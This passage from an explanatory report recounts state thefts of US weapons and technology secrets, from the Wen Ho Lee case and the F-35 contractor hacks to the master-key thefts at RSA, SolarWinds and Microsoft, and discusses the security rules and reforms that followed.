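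Lee had attracted the FBI's attention before. In 1982 he telephoned a Livermore scientist who was under investigation for espionage. Lee said he had read that the man was dismissed over trips to China and Taiwan and wanted to avoid the same trouble. He then helped the FBI with that case and passed a polygraph in 1984. The FBI opened its W-88 investigation in September 1995 but had only one or two agents on it the following year. In August 1997 the Justice Department turned down a request to wiretap Lee, partly because the FBI had not ruled out other people with the same access. That month the FBI's director told the Energy Department that it did not need to leave Lee in place for the investigation, but Lee kept his access to weapon secrets until December 1998.

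That month he took another polygraph. He disclosed that two Chinese weapon scientists had come to his hotel room during an approved trip to China in 1988 and asked about detonation points in a warhead. He said he had told them he did not know and did not want to discuss it. He had left the hotel meeting out of his trip report for fear of getting into trouble. The examiners told him he had passed. In January 1999 the FBI's field office questioned whether he was the right suspect, but in February the FBI tested him again and told him he had failed. On 7 March, with the story now in the newspapers, agents told him falsely that he had failed the December test too. They threatened him with arrest and electrocution and demanded a confession. Los Alamos fired him the next day.

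By then the FBI had searched Lee's office and discovered that in 1993 and 1994 he had moved weapon codes from the laboratory's classified computers to an open network and then copied them onto portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. Prosecutors counted ten tapes and could not account for seven. Lee said he had made the tapes as backups in case the laboratory changed its computers again, and that he had destroyed the missing ones. He admitted breaking security rules.

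The FBI could have learned of the copying years earlier. In April 1995 Lee signed a waiver that let Los Alamos inspect his computer use, but a counterintelligence official overlooked the waiver in the files. A search that year would have found the first transfers and might have stopped him from making the 1997 tape.

In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, some of which carried a possible life sentence. The grand jury did not accuse him of passing anything to a foreign government. A judge denied him bail, and his jailers kept him in solitary confinement, shackled much of the time. The case collapsed the following summer. John Richter, a leading weapons expert, testified that 99 percent of the material was already public. An FBI agent admitted that he had testified inaccurately about Lee at an earlier bail hearing. It also emerged that the government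 had raised the files' classification only after firing Lee.

On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, apologised for the "unfair manner" of his detention, and said top officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". The prosecutors defended the deal as their best chance of learning what had happened to the tapes. FBI agents later dug through a landfill where Lee said he had thrown them away, but reportedly did not find them.

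None of this showed how China had learned about the W-88. The codes Lee copied simulate explosions, whereas the Chinese report described particular warheads. If that report dates from 1988, Lee copied the files at least five years too late to be its source. By November 1999 investigators had reportedly traced errors in the Chinese description to one of the organisations that assemble the weapon, possibly Sandia, its operator Lockheed Martin, or the Navy. Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor who reviewed the investigation for the Justice Department, found that the FBI had spent "years investigating the wrong crime". In May 2001 Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee and still defended the case against Lee, said he had no doubt that espionage had occurred, but that nobody yet knew "how, and from whom" China got the information.

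The case did expose a security weakness at Los Alamos. Whatever his motives, Lee had moved weapon codes onto an open network and carried them away on tape, and nobody noticed for years.

### Two earlier cases

Gwo-bao Min was the Livermore scientist whom Lee telephoned. The FBI suspected him of giving China information about a neutron warhead in the late 1970s or early 1980s. China tested a neutron bomb in 1988. Min lost his job, but prosecutors never charged him because they had too little evidence.

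Peter Lee, another physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, did confess. He admitted in 1997 that he had told weapon scientists in China about classified research that used lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions, during a visit in 1985. The government had declassified the laser information by the time he confessed. He spent a year in a halfway house. His lawyer said he was not a spy and had wanted to help Chinese colleagues and improve his own reputation there. His case fits the method that Rudman's panel thought worked best for China, drawing facts out of unprepared scientists in seemingly innocent conversation. Fences and document controls do little to stop this, because the scientist carries the secret abroad in memory.

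### The reforms and their costs

Rudman's panel said the Energy Department had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever encountered. The laboratories' guards, gates and alarms were among the most advanced in the world, but their staff vetting, computer security and counterintelligence were weak. Officials had known about these weaknesses for decades. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and its permanent staff defeated one reform after another by waiting for the secretary to leave. Clinton ordered counterintelligence reforms in February 1998, but the laboratories did not receive the department's plan for carrying them out until March 1999.

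The scandal finally brought more money. The department's counterintelligence budget rose from $7.6 million in fiscal year 1998 to $15.6 million in 1999, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson requested $31.2 million for 2000. The 1999 budget was still only about a quarter of one percent of the roughly $6 billion the department spent on weapons operations. Richardson also planned to combine the department's security funds into a single $800 million budget. He raised his request for computer security from $2 million to $35 million, but Congress refused the increase because it wanted better management first.

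Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency inside the Energy Department, to run the weapons work. It opened on 1 March 2000 with about 2,000 employees from the department. Clinton, who disliked the law, had told Richardson to run the agency himself until further notice, and some officials held the same job in both organisations. A House panel warned that this arrangement would violate the law. The agency got its own head, General John Gordon, in June.

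Officials scaled back other measures that conflicted with the laboratories' need for scientists. Richardson first considered polygraphs for more than 5,000 employees, then for about 1,000, and by December 1999 for about 800. Congress suspended visits by citizens of countries on a sensitive list until security officials could certify the safeguards, although foreign visitors were reportedly not the main concern in the known cases. Within two months, Richardson announced that he would start granting exceptions to restore the balance "between security and science".

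The damage to recruitment and morale is harder to measure. Johnston and colleagues argued that restrictions on contact with outside scientists would make the laboratories less attractive when they already had trouble finding top people. They also feared that the Cox report had cast suspicion on Asian-born scientists throughout American industry. These were forecasts, and Johnston and colleagues gave no figures for resignations or unfilled posts. Richardson set up a task force on racial profiling to address the second problem. The United States had proposed joint work between China and the laboratories on safeguarding nuclear material and verifying arms treaties, which China postponed or cancelled.

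### Did the spending buy protection?

The best evidence of improvement comes from the department's own ratings. In spring 1999 its reviewers rated computer security "marginal" at Los Alamos and Livermore and "satisfactory" at Sandia. By September Los Alamos had risen to satisfactory, but Sandia had dropped to marginal and Livermore was still marginal. In January 2000 the department's security chief said it was now almost impossible for employees to move secrets from classified to unclassified computers. If he was right, the reforms had closed the route Wen Ho Lee used, which was probably their most useful effect.

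They had not closed simpler routes. Later in 2000, two computer hard drives containing nuclear secrets disappeared at Los Alamos and then turned up again. In Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), Rudman said this was no surprise, because his panel had warned of massive holes in the laboratory's security a year earlier and nothing had happened. He told the department to stop "hiring four-star generals" and install the kind of security found at a remote Army post. The disappearance doesn't prove that a foreign state copied the drives, but finding them again could not by itself rule that out.

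Counterintelligence had its own weak points. In 2003 Livermore suspended one of its counterintelligence officials, William Cleveland, who had led the Min investigation while at the FBI. The press had reported that he had a relationship with Katrina Leung, an FBI informant whom the bureau suspected of also working for China. Livermore said the FBI had not told it of any compromised laboratory secrets, and prosecutors never charged Leung with espionage.

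A few years without a known theft after 1999 would be weak evidence that thefts had stopped, because a theft can take years to confirm. If the walk-in's report dates from 1988, the United States took at least seven years to confirm the loss of W-88 design information, and did so only when China's own agent handed over the proof.

The reforms may also have protected the wrong places. The armed forces and their contractors had long held warhead data, and the new laboratory rules did not cover them. In 2000, after reviewing 13,000 pages of secret Chinese documents, American intelligence agencies reportedly concluded that China had taken more classified missile technology, including heat-shield data, than nuclear weapon secrets. The investigation shifted to the Pentagon, its facilities and its contractors, and the Pentagon decided to hire 450 counterintelligence specialists.

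## How did F-35 and other stealth aircraft data leave defense contractors?

Hackers took most of the data from contractors' computer networks. Much of it was valuable, though the government had never classified it. At least one engineer also sold stealth know-how in person. The biggest known target was the F-35, or Joint Strike Fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapons program. ABC News' *Fighter Jet Hack Far From First Government Breach* (2009) lists Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems as the main contractors, and many smaller firms in several countries make parts. Stealth aircraft rely on their shape, coatings and cooled exhaust to hide from radar and heat sensors, so their design data can help an enemy detect or copy them.

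### The F-35 intrusions

The theft became public in April 2009, when the Wall Street Journal's *Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project* (Gorman, Cole and Dreazen) reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. Its sources were current and former officials. The break-ins went back to at least 2007, and investigators were still finding evidence of them in 2008. According to Reuters' summary of the story, the intruders got in through weaknesses in the networks of two or three contractors. They did not reach the most sensitive material, because it was on computers with no internet connection. Former officials traced the attacks to China, which denied involvement.

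The intruders encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators could tell that they had taken a lot but not exactly what. This made discovering the theft much less useful, because the F-35's builders had to guess which parts of the design to change.

Lockheed disputed the Journal's story and said it knew of no breach of classified information. A Pentagon spokesman said he was not aware of any specific concerns. The Journal's sources had said that the most sensitive files were out of reach, so both statements could be true even if Lockheed had lost terabytes of unclassified data.

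The evidence that F-35 data leaked from BAE Systems is weaker. In a March 2008 report, the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the department's oversight of security at BAE and warned that unauthorised access to the company's buildings and computers might have compromised F-35 technology. That October the inspector general withdrew the report for lack of "sufficient appropriate evidence" that anything had leaked, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*. The report's criticism of oversight is more credible, since later audits found similar problems at other contractors.

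The 50 terabytes often given as the F-35 loss is the total for a family of Chinese intrusions. The figure comes from a National Security Agency slide leaked by Edward Snowden and published by Der Spiegel in January 2015. The stolen data included officers' personnel records, air refuelling schedules, missile and submarine designs, and contractors' research on the B-2 bomber and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Nobody has published the F-35's share, so "several terabytes" remains the better figure for that aircraft. The slide also lists a cost of more than $100 million for assessing the damage and rebuilding networks.

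Two disclosures in 2013 made the theft hard to doubt. In May the Washington Post published a list from a confidential report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The list contained more than two dozen weapons whose designs intruders had compromised, including the F-35, the Patriot missile and the Black Hawk helicopter. It did not show how much the intruders had taken, or whether they had taken it from the government or from contractors. The Pentagon responded that it had full confidence in its weapons.

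In June Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, testified to a Senate panel about the F-35. He was fairly confident that classified material was safe but "not at all confident" about unclassified material. He said a lot of it was being stolen, which saved rivals time and money on their own designs. Whether China's fighters benefited is harder to establish. Kendall's testimony is probably the best public evidence on the F-35, because he spoke on the record, was responsible for the program and had good reason to play the problem down.

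Attackers kept trying. In 2011, intruders used secrets stolen from the security firm RSA to target Lockheed. In March 2026, pro-Iranian hackers claimed to have stolen F-35 data too, but hackers often exaggerate what they have.

### Su Bin and the C-17

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, helped two hackers in China steal data from US defense contractors. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems*, the conspiracy involved Chinese military officers. Su told the hackers which people and companies to target. Once they were inside a network, they sent him lists of its files, and he picked the ones to steal. He also translated stolen documents and wrote reports on their value. The hackers could break into a network without knowing much about aircraft, but they needed someone with that knowledge to judge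 which files were worth stealing.

The Register (2016) reports that the three took data on 32 American projects between October 2008 and March 2014. They claimed to have taken 630,000 files, about 65 gigabytes, on the C-17 military cargo plane, and investigators believed they had also taken 220 megabytes on the F-22. They obtained F-35 test documents as well, and Su wrote that the stolen data would help China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". The several terabytes from the earlier F-35 intrusions would be dozens of times larger than the C-17 data, but size is only a rough guide to value because thieves with an expert to choose the files need fewer of them.

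The FBI's complaint against Su quotes a report from the hackers to their superiors. They said they first entered the network of Boeing, the C-17's maker, in January 2010, after months of preparation. They called the network complex and well defended, and put the cost of the operation at 2.7 million yuan, roughly $400,000. They had a motive to make the job sound both difficult and cheap, but if the figure is even roughly right, Boeing's defences did not make the theft expensive for a state.

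Canadian police arrested Su in British Columbia in 2014. He pleaded guilty in March 2016 to conspiring to break into protected computers and to violate arms export law. A judge sentenced him that July to 46 months in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California (*Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Computer Systems*). The two hackers stayed in China and never appeared in an American court.

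### A firm with one IT employee

A thief can often get similar data without breaking into a company like Boeing. In July 2016 intruders broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees, four steps down the chain of defense contracts. One person ran all its computers and had held the job for nine months. Mitchell Clarke, an official at Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, described the case at a conference in Sydney in October 2017.

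The intruders entered through a year-old software flaw in the firm's help-desk website. Every server had the same administrator password, so they could then go anywhere in the network. They could have got in even more easily, because some of the firm's internet services still accepted "admin" or "guest" as both the username and the password.

The intruders took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, two other military aircraft, a guidance kit for bombs and several Australian naval vessels. One diagram of a warship was so detailed that a viewer could measure the distance between the captain's chair and the navigator's. The firm had not discovered the theft when a partner organisation told the government about it in November, about four months after the break-in.

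The defence industry minister pointed out that the data was commercial and not classified, and said the government was not to blame for a small company's lax security. But some of the data fell under American arms export rules, so Washington considered it sensitive. The government did not identify the intruders. A moderately skilled criminal could have taken the data, and the minister acknowledged that the intruders might not have worked for a state.

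### An engineer who sold what he knew

Noshir Gowadia worked for Northrop, the B-2's maker, from 1968 to 1986 and had top secret access. He later worked at Los Alamos and set up his own consulting firm in 1999. According to *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*, from the Air Force Office of Special Investigations, he went to China six times between 2003 and 2005 to help engineers design an exhaust nozzle that would make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking weapons to detect.

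Prosecutors said he needed money for the $15,000-a-month mortgage on his Maui house, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011). China paid him at least $110,000, enough for about seven months of payments. His lawyers argued that he gave China only unclassified information. In August 2010 a jury convicted him on 14 counts, five of them for the missile work, and acquitted him on three charges of illegally passing on information, according to AFOSI. A judge sentenced him to 32 years.

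Network security at Northrop could not have stopped Gowadia, who had left the company 17 years before his first working trip to China. He carried the knowledge in his head, along with the practical judgement an engineer needs to adapt an idea from a bomber to a missile. A spy service can't easily get that judgement from stolen files. But he was easier to catch than the hackers because he had to find customers, and he marketed himself so aggressively that investigators noticed. They searched his home in October 2005, about two years after the China trips began, whereas Su's group operated for more than five years.

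### Why unclassified data was worth stealing

The government keeps classified files on separate networks and gives access only to people with clearances. By most accounts this worked fairly well for the F-35. But building and maintaining an aircraft also requires unclassified documents, such as drawings and tolerances for machine shops, schedules for test crews, and manuals for mechanics. Officials may reasonably decide that leaking any one of these would do no serious harm, but someone who collects thousands of them can still learn a lot about the aircraft.

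The government has an intermediate category, controlled unclassified information, for material that agencies do not classify but that the law requires or allows them to protect. Classifying everything would be expensive, because every small supplier would need cleared staff and separate computers. The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency.

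The number of companies holding the data matters as much as how well each one protects it. Suppose 50 suppliers have a copy of the same file, and each has a 2% chance of losing it to a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one of them loses it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰,

or about 64%. Halving each supplier's risk would bring this down to about 40%, and so would giving the file to only 25 suppliers. (This treats the break-ins as independent. A spy who looks for the weakest supplier will do better.) Sending out fewer copies is often cheaper than improving security at every company, although some suppliers do need the file.

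### Rules for contractors

The United States responded mainly by setting minimum standards. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from NIST 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The requirements cover areas such as logins, file access, software flaws and the response to break-ins. Contractors that hold only less sensitive contract information have to meet 15 requirements. At first, contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance.

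The rules for protecting Pentagon data on contractors' networks did not work well. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019) notes that contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon between March 2015 and June 2018, about six a month. The secretary of defense requested the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), for which auditors picked 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. They found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules. The audit does not show how common the failures were across the industry, because it covered only nine companies and they were not chosen at random. But auditors continued to find weaknesses, and a 2022 DoD Office of Inspector General report on military research data warned that problems could go undetected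 because a newer rule did not apply to existing contracts.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it set up in 2020 and simplified in 2024. CMMC mostly checks whether companies follow the existing rules. At Level 1, companies holding basic contract information assess themselves every year. At Level 2, most companies with defense-related controlled information would need an outside firm to check all 110 requirements every three years. At Level 3, for the most critical information, government assessors check 24 additional requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats.

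### What the rules cost

The Pentagon estimated that CMMC would cost $4.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year, depending on how it discounted future costs, according to GAO's *Department of Defense* (2024). That is about $20,000 a year for each of 200,000 companies. The Pentagon expected a single assessment to cost between $4,042 and $117,768.

The Level 2 estimates leave out the largest expense for many companies, which is installing the security controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) explains that the estimates cover only preparing for an assessment, carrying it out and reporting the result. The Pentagon reasoned that contracts already required the controls. That makes sense when estimating what a new rule adds, but it understates the cost to a company that had never installed them.

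The Small Business Administration (SBA 2026), a federal agency that supports small firms, estimated that total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. These are upper figures from an agency that wanted relief for small firms, so a typical firm may well pay less. Still, $593,800 is more than Su's hackers said they spent on the C-17 theft. One operation is a poor measure of what China spends on hacking, but an attacker can concentrate on one company while the Pentagon has to worry about all of them.

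Outside checks also started slowly. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*, a blog post from a firm in the compliance business, put the certified share at 1.4% about six months before the November 2026 deadline. Many other companies may have had decent security without a certificate, but there were too few assessors to check them all. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms at the end of 2025, so each would have had to certify more than 800 companies. Pentagon auditors also found gaps in how the assessors were vetted, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*.

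### The 2026 suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments due to start that November. Officials said the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defense work (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, acknowledged that there were not enough assessors to meet the deadline (Lopez, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). The 110 requirements still apply, but for now companies assess themselves and the government checks a selection of them.

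This largely restores the arrangement that the inspector general found inadequate in 2019. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the Pentagon that nothing can replace third-party checks. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the audits support its claim because they found companies failing to meet rules they had agreed to follow.

Davies objected mainly to the kind of checking, arguing that "Compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment records a company's defences on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, also reports her complaint that CMMC had nothing on protecting production-line machines. By September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half favoured the pause. In late October its task force outlined short-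 and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

It is hard to say how many thefts the rules have prevented. The 2019 audit and the low number of certificates show that compliance was patchy, but neither measures what spies took. The rules would probably have helped the Australian firm, because the basic requirements cover default passwords and old software flaws. They would have done less against Su's hackers, who by their own account got past the defences of a company that could spend far more on security.

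Contractors also told the Pentagon that it labels controlled information inconsistently, which leaves them unsure what they have to protect. A supplier that cannot tell which files need protection must either pay to protect all of them or risk leaving out the ones a spy wants. Better labelling would take the Pentagon some effort, but it could let small firms keep sensitive files on a few well-protected computers and spend less on securing the others.

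## How have states stolen master keys from technology firms?

State hackers have stolen master keys by breaking into an ordinary part of a network and working their way towards the key. A master key is a cryptographic secret that gives access to many accounts, devices or messages. In 2011 hackers took the secrets behind millions of login devices from RSA, a security company. In 2020 Russian spies copied keys from organisations that used SolarWinds software. In the most serious case, in 2023, Chinese hackers used a Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, and nobody has established how they got the key.

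### Small secrets that open many doors

The hackers who took F-35 data had to copy terabytes, pick out the useful files and find engineers who could apply them. A signing key is commonly 256 bytes (2,048 bits), about as long as two or three short sentences. Limiting a network to 100 kilobytes a second would make stealing model weights take months, but a key would still get out in about three thousandths of a second.

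A thief can also use a master key immediately, without stealing anything else. Using it well takes some expertise in login systems, but no factory or test site. One key can cover millions of accounts, so its theft can expose all of them at once, even if the company protects each account carefully.

A stolen key works only while the owner's systems accept it, so an owner who learns of the theft can revoke the key by setting those systems to reject it. Owners cannot do this with a stolen drawing or a stolen copy of an AI model. How much a thief gains from a stolen key therefore depends heavily on how long the theft stays hidden, and each use of the key risks exposing the theft.

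Online services use signing keys to confirm users' identities. When someone logs in to a service such as email, a login server checks the password and any second proof of identity. It then issues a login token, a short digital pass that identifies the person, and signs it with a private key. The email server has a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If the signature is valid, the email server accepts the token without asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the private key can therefore forge tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

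A token seed is a secret number inside a small device that displays a login code, which changes every minute or so. The customer's login server has a copy of the same number. Lecture slides from Boston University give the rule for RSA's devices as

code = H(seed, time, serial number),

where H is a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the code to the seed. The device and the server do the same calculation and get the same answer, so the server knows that the person logging in has the device. A thief with the seed can do the calculation too.

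### RSA's seeds and the attack on Lockheed

RSA, then a division of the storage company EMC, sold these devices under the name SecurID. More than 40 million people used them, including staff at banks, government agencies and arms makers.

In early 2011 the attackers emailed a spreadsheet called "2011 Recruitment plan" to four RSA employees, according to eWeek's *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*. RSA's mail filter put the message in the junk folder, but one employee took it out and opened the attachment. Route Fifty's *RSA hack exploited Flash vulnerability* (2011) explains that the file used a zero-day in Adobe Flash to install a back door. RSA revealed little at the time about how it stored the seeds, but they cannot have been well isolated, because the intruders got from an employee's computer to the SecurID data over the network.

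RSA's security team noticed the attack while it was still going on, which was unusual. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, RSA's executive chairman, Coviello (2011), cited a survey in which victims learned of 86% of breaches from outsiders. But the team was too late to stop the data from leaving, and RSA then wasted much of the advantage of early detection. It announced the theft on 17 March and advised customers on protecting themselves, but said it was confident that the stolen information did not allow a successful direct attack on them (Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*). Eleven weeks later, on 2 June, it confirmed that attackers had used the information against Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main builder, and only then offered many customers new devices.

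Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin* reports that the attackers first broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers, then entered Lockheed's network as an authorised user. They had a business partner's valid login details, including the SecurID code. "We almost missed it," Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity, says in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). His staff at first took the intruder for a new member of the department. They became suspicious when the user kept trying to open files unrelated to the job and to move data out in stages. They watched for a while, then shut the intruder out.

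Adegbite said Lockheed lost no information, and credited a multimillion-dollar system that tracked intruders and blocked their attempts to take data out. A company has an obvious interest in saying this, but his admission that Lockheed nearly missed the attack makes the account more believable. He also argued that keeping every intruder out costs too much and that stopping them from leaving with anything useful matters more. That makes sense for aircraft designs, but it would have helped RSA much less, because a few seeds are small enough to hide easily in ordinary traffic.

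Lockheed was probably not the only target. Coviello testified in October 2011 that RSA knew of one attack that had used the stolen information. But General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, said in written testimony quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Top national security official pins RSA breach on China* (2012) that intruders had breached some users outside the Pentagon soon after the theft. Executives at L-3, another defense contractor, also spoke of cloned SecurID devices, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. RSA was counting only cases it had confirmed, while Alexander could draw on classified reports. Alexander also blamed China for the theft, but the accounts of his testimony include no evidence for this.

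The repair was slow because the seeds were inside physical devices. Lockheed replaced 45,000 devices, reset every user's password and added another step to its remote login (Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*). In its second-quarter results, EMC (2011) expected the theft to reduce that year's net income by $56 million, or about $1.40 for each SecurID user. EMC did not need part of the money it had set aside. Much of the harm fell on RSA's customers rather than on RSA, whose revenue still grew 13% in the quarter when it had to admit that its reassurance was wrong.

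### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russian hackers got into the company and added malicious code to Orion updates. SolarWinds then signed the updates without knowing about the code, so the hackers didn't need to steal its signing key. From March 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed a tainted update.

The attackers went further into only some of these networks. There they gained administrator privileges and, in some cases, copied the key that the victim's own login server used to sign its tokens. With that key, they could impersonate any of the organisation's users, including the most privileged (Microsoft, 2020). Strong passwords and second factors did not prevent this, because a forged token bypasses the step where the server asks for them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) attributes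 the forgeries to APT29, a group that works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

Defenders had years of warning. Hackers had known and used the technique since at least 2017, according to an NSA advisory quoted in Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)*. The victims included government departments with large security budgets, but many organisations kept the signing key on an ordinary server, where an intruder with administrator privileges could access it.

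FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, discovered the campaign in December 2020, about nine months after the first tainted updates. Two months later Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The hackers used forged tokens in only some of these cases.

Removing Orion was not enough to get the hackers out. Dark Reading's *NSA, CISA Warn of Attacks on Federated Authentication* reports that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, was investigating forged tokens at organisations where it had found no tainted copy of Orion. Victims had to replace their signing keys and make sure the intruders no longer had administrator powers, or the intruders could have copied the new keys just as easily. Each organisation paid for its own repairs, so there is no reliable figure for the total cost.

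The technique still works. In *The 'Ghost' in the Database*, published by the security firm Mandiant in July, Mathew (2026) calls it one of the most effective ways to forge identities on Microsoft's systems.

### Microsoft's 2016 key

The Russian hackers had to steal a separate key from each organisation, but in 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 could do much more with a single key. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major hacks for the US government.

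Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. It planned to retire the key in March 2021, but kept delaying. Its business login system replaced keys automatically, but staff had to replace keys in the older consumer system by hand. Microsoft stopped these manual replacements in 2021 after the process was linked to a major outage. Nobody received an alert when a key grew too old.

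A consumer key should not have opened business accounts, but Microsoft had started publishing the public keys for both systems in one place and had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart. Some applications, including business email, therefore accepted tokens signed with either kind of key. Together, the two mistakes let Storm-0558 access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

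The group used the stolen key against few targets. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador in Beijing. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state visited China. Microsoft thinks the hackers limited their targets to avoid detection, which would make sense because Microsoft could revoke the key once it discovered the theft.

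The State Department caught the group. It had paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access, and its analysts had written an alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual activity in the log. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway and called Microsoft on 16 June 2023. Few if any of the other victims had bought the same log. Without the State Department's modest extra spending, the group might well have gone on reading email for much longer.

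The first known break-in was on 15 May, a month before the State Department noticed. Microsoft kept the relevant records for only 30 days, so earlier break-ins can't be ruled out. Storm-0558 may have stolen the key about two years earlier. It was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, using the account of an engineer who had joined when Microsoft bought a smaller company, Affirmed Networks. Microsoft believes the group had hacked the engineer's computer before the purchase.

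Microsoft suspects that the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It soon realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. By then its investigators had examined 46 theories, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer, without settling on one. They also could not rule out the theft of other keys.

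Revoking the key worked well. Microsoft invalidated it on 24 June and almost immediately saw the hackers fall back on phishing, sending deceptive messages to obtain people's passwords. Microsoft no longer signed anything with the key, so every login that used it had to be forged, which helped the company identify the victims.

The board's report gives no total for the cost of repair, but victims put a good deal of effort into the response. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent its first two days collecting phones and other devices because of a mistaken early theory from Microsoft. The Commerce Department could not examine past activity in its mailboxes because it had not paid for the premium log and Microsoft had not kept the data. Some people mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam and ignored them, so FBI agents notified the account owners.

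The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It was right about this key, which would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on time. But Microsoft may not have been able to keep the group out altogether. Google's investigators linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to both the RSA theft and a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Hackers who had targeted login systems for that long might have found a newer key or another way in.

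### What limits the theft of keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request and is built never to release it. If the key stays inside, an intruder cannot steal it and has to remain in the network to misuse it, which gives the defender more chances to notice. However, an intruder who controls the server connected to the module can still use the key to sign things.

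DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. It had hardware modules to protect its signing keys, but in July 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google and spy on internet users at about 300,000 IP addresses, almost all in Iran. Many people suspected the Iranian government, though nobody has proved it. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but didn't disclose it. When the public found out at the end of August, browser makers stopped trusting all its certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

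Replacing keys on a schedule, known as rotation, limits the damage from thefts that nobody has discovered. If a company changes a key every month, a stolen copy works for a month at most, and for about two weeks on average if the theft is equally likely on any day. If Storm-0558 did take Microsoft's key by August 2021, monthly rotation would have made it useless by the end of September. But rotation achieves little if the thief can come back for the next key, so it works best with hardware modules.

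After fixing the flaw that let an intruder in, a company also has to replace its keys. In July 2025 hackers, including two groups that Microsoft tied to the Chinese government, broke into document servers running Microsoft's SharePoint software and stole their machine keys. A server uses these keys to check that data it receives is data it produced. Installing Microsoft's fix did not cancel the stolen keys, so Microsoft told customers to replace them too. The reported victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which Congress created after the warhead scandal.

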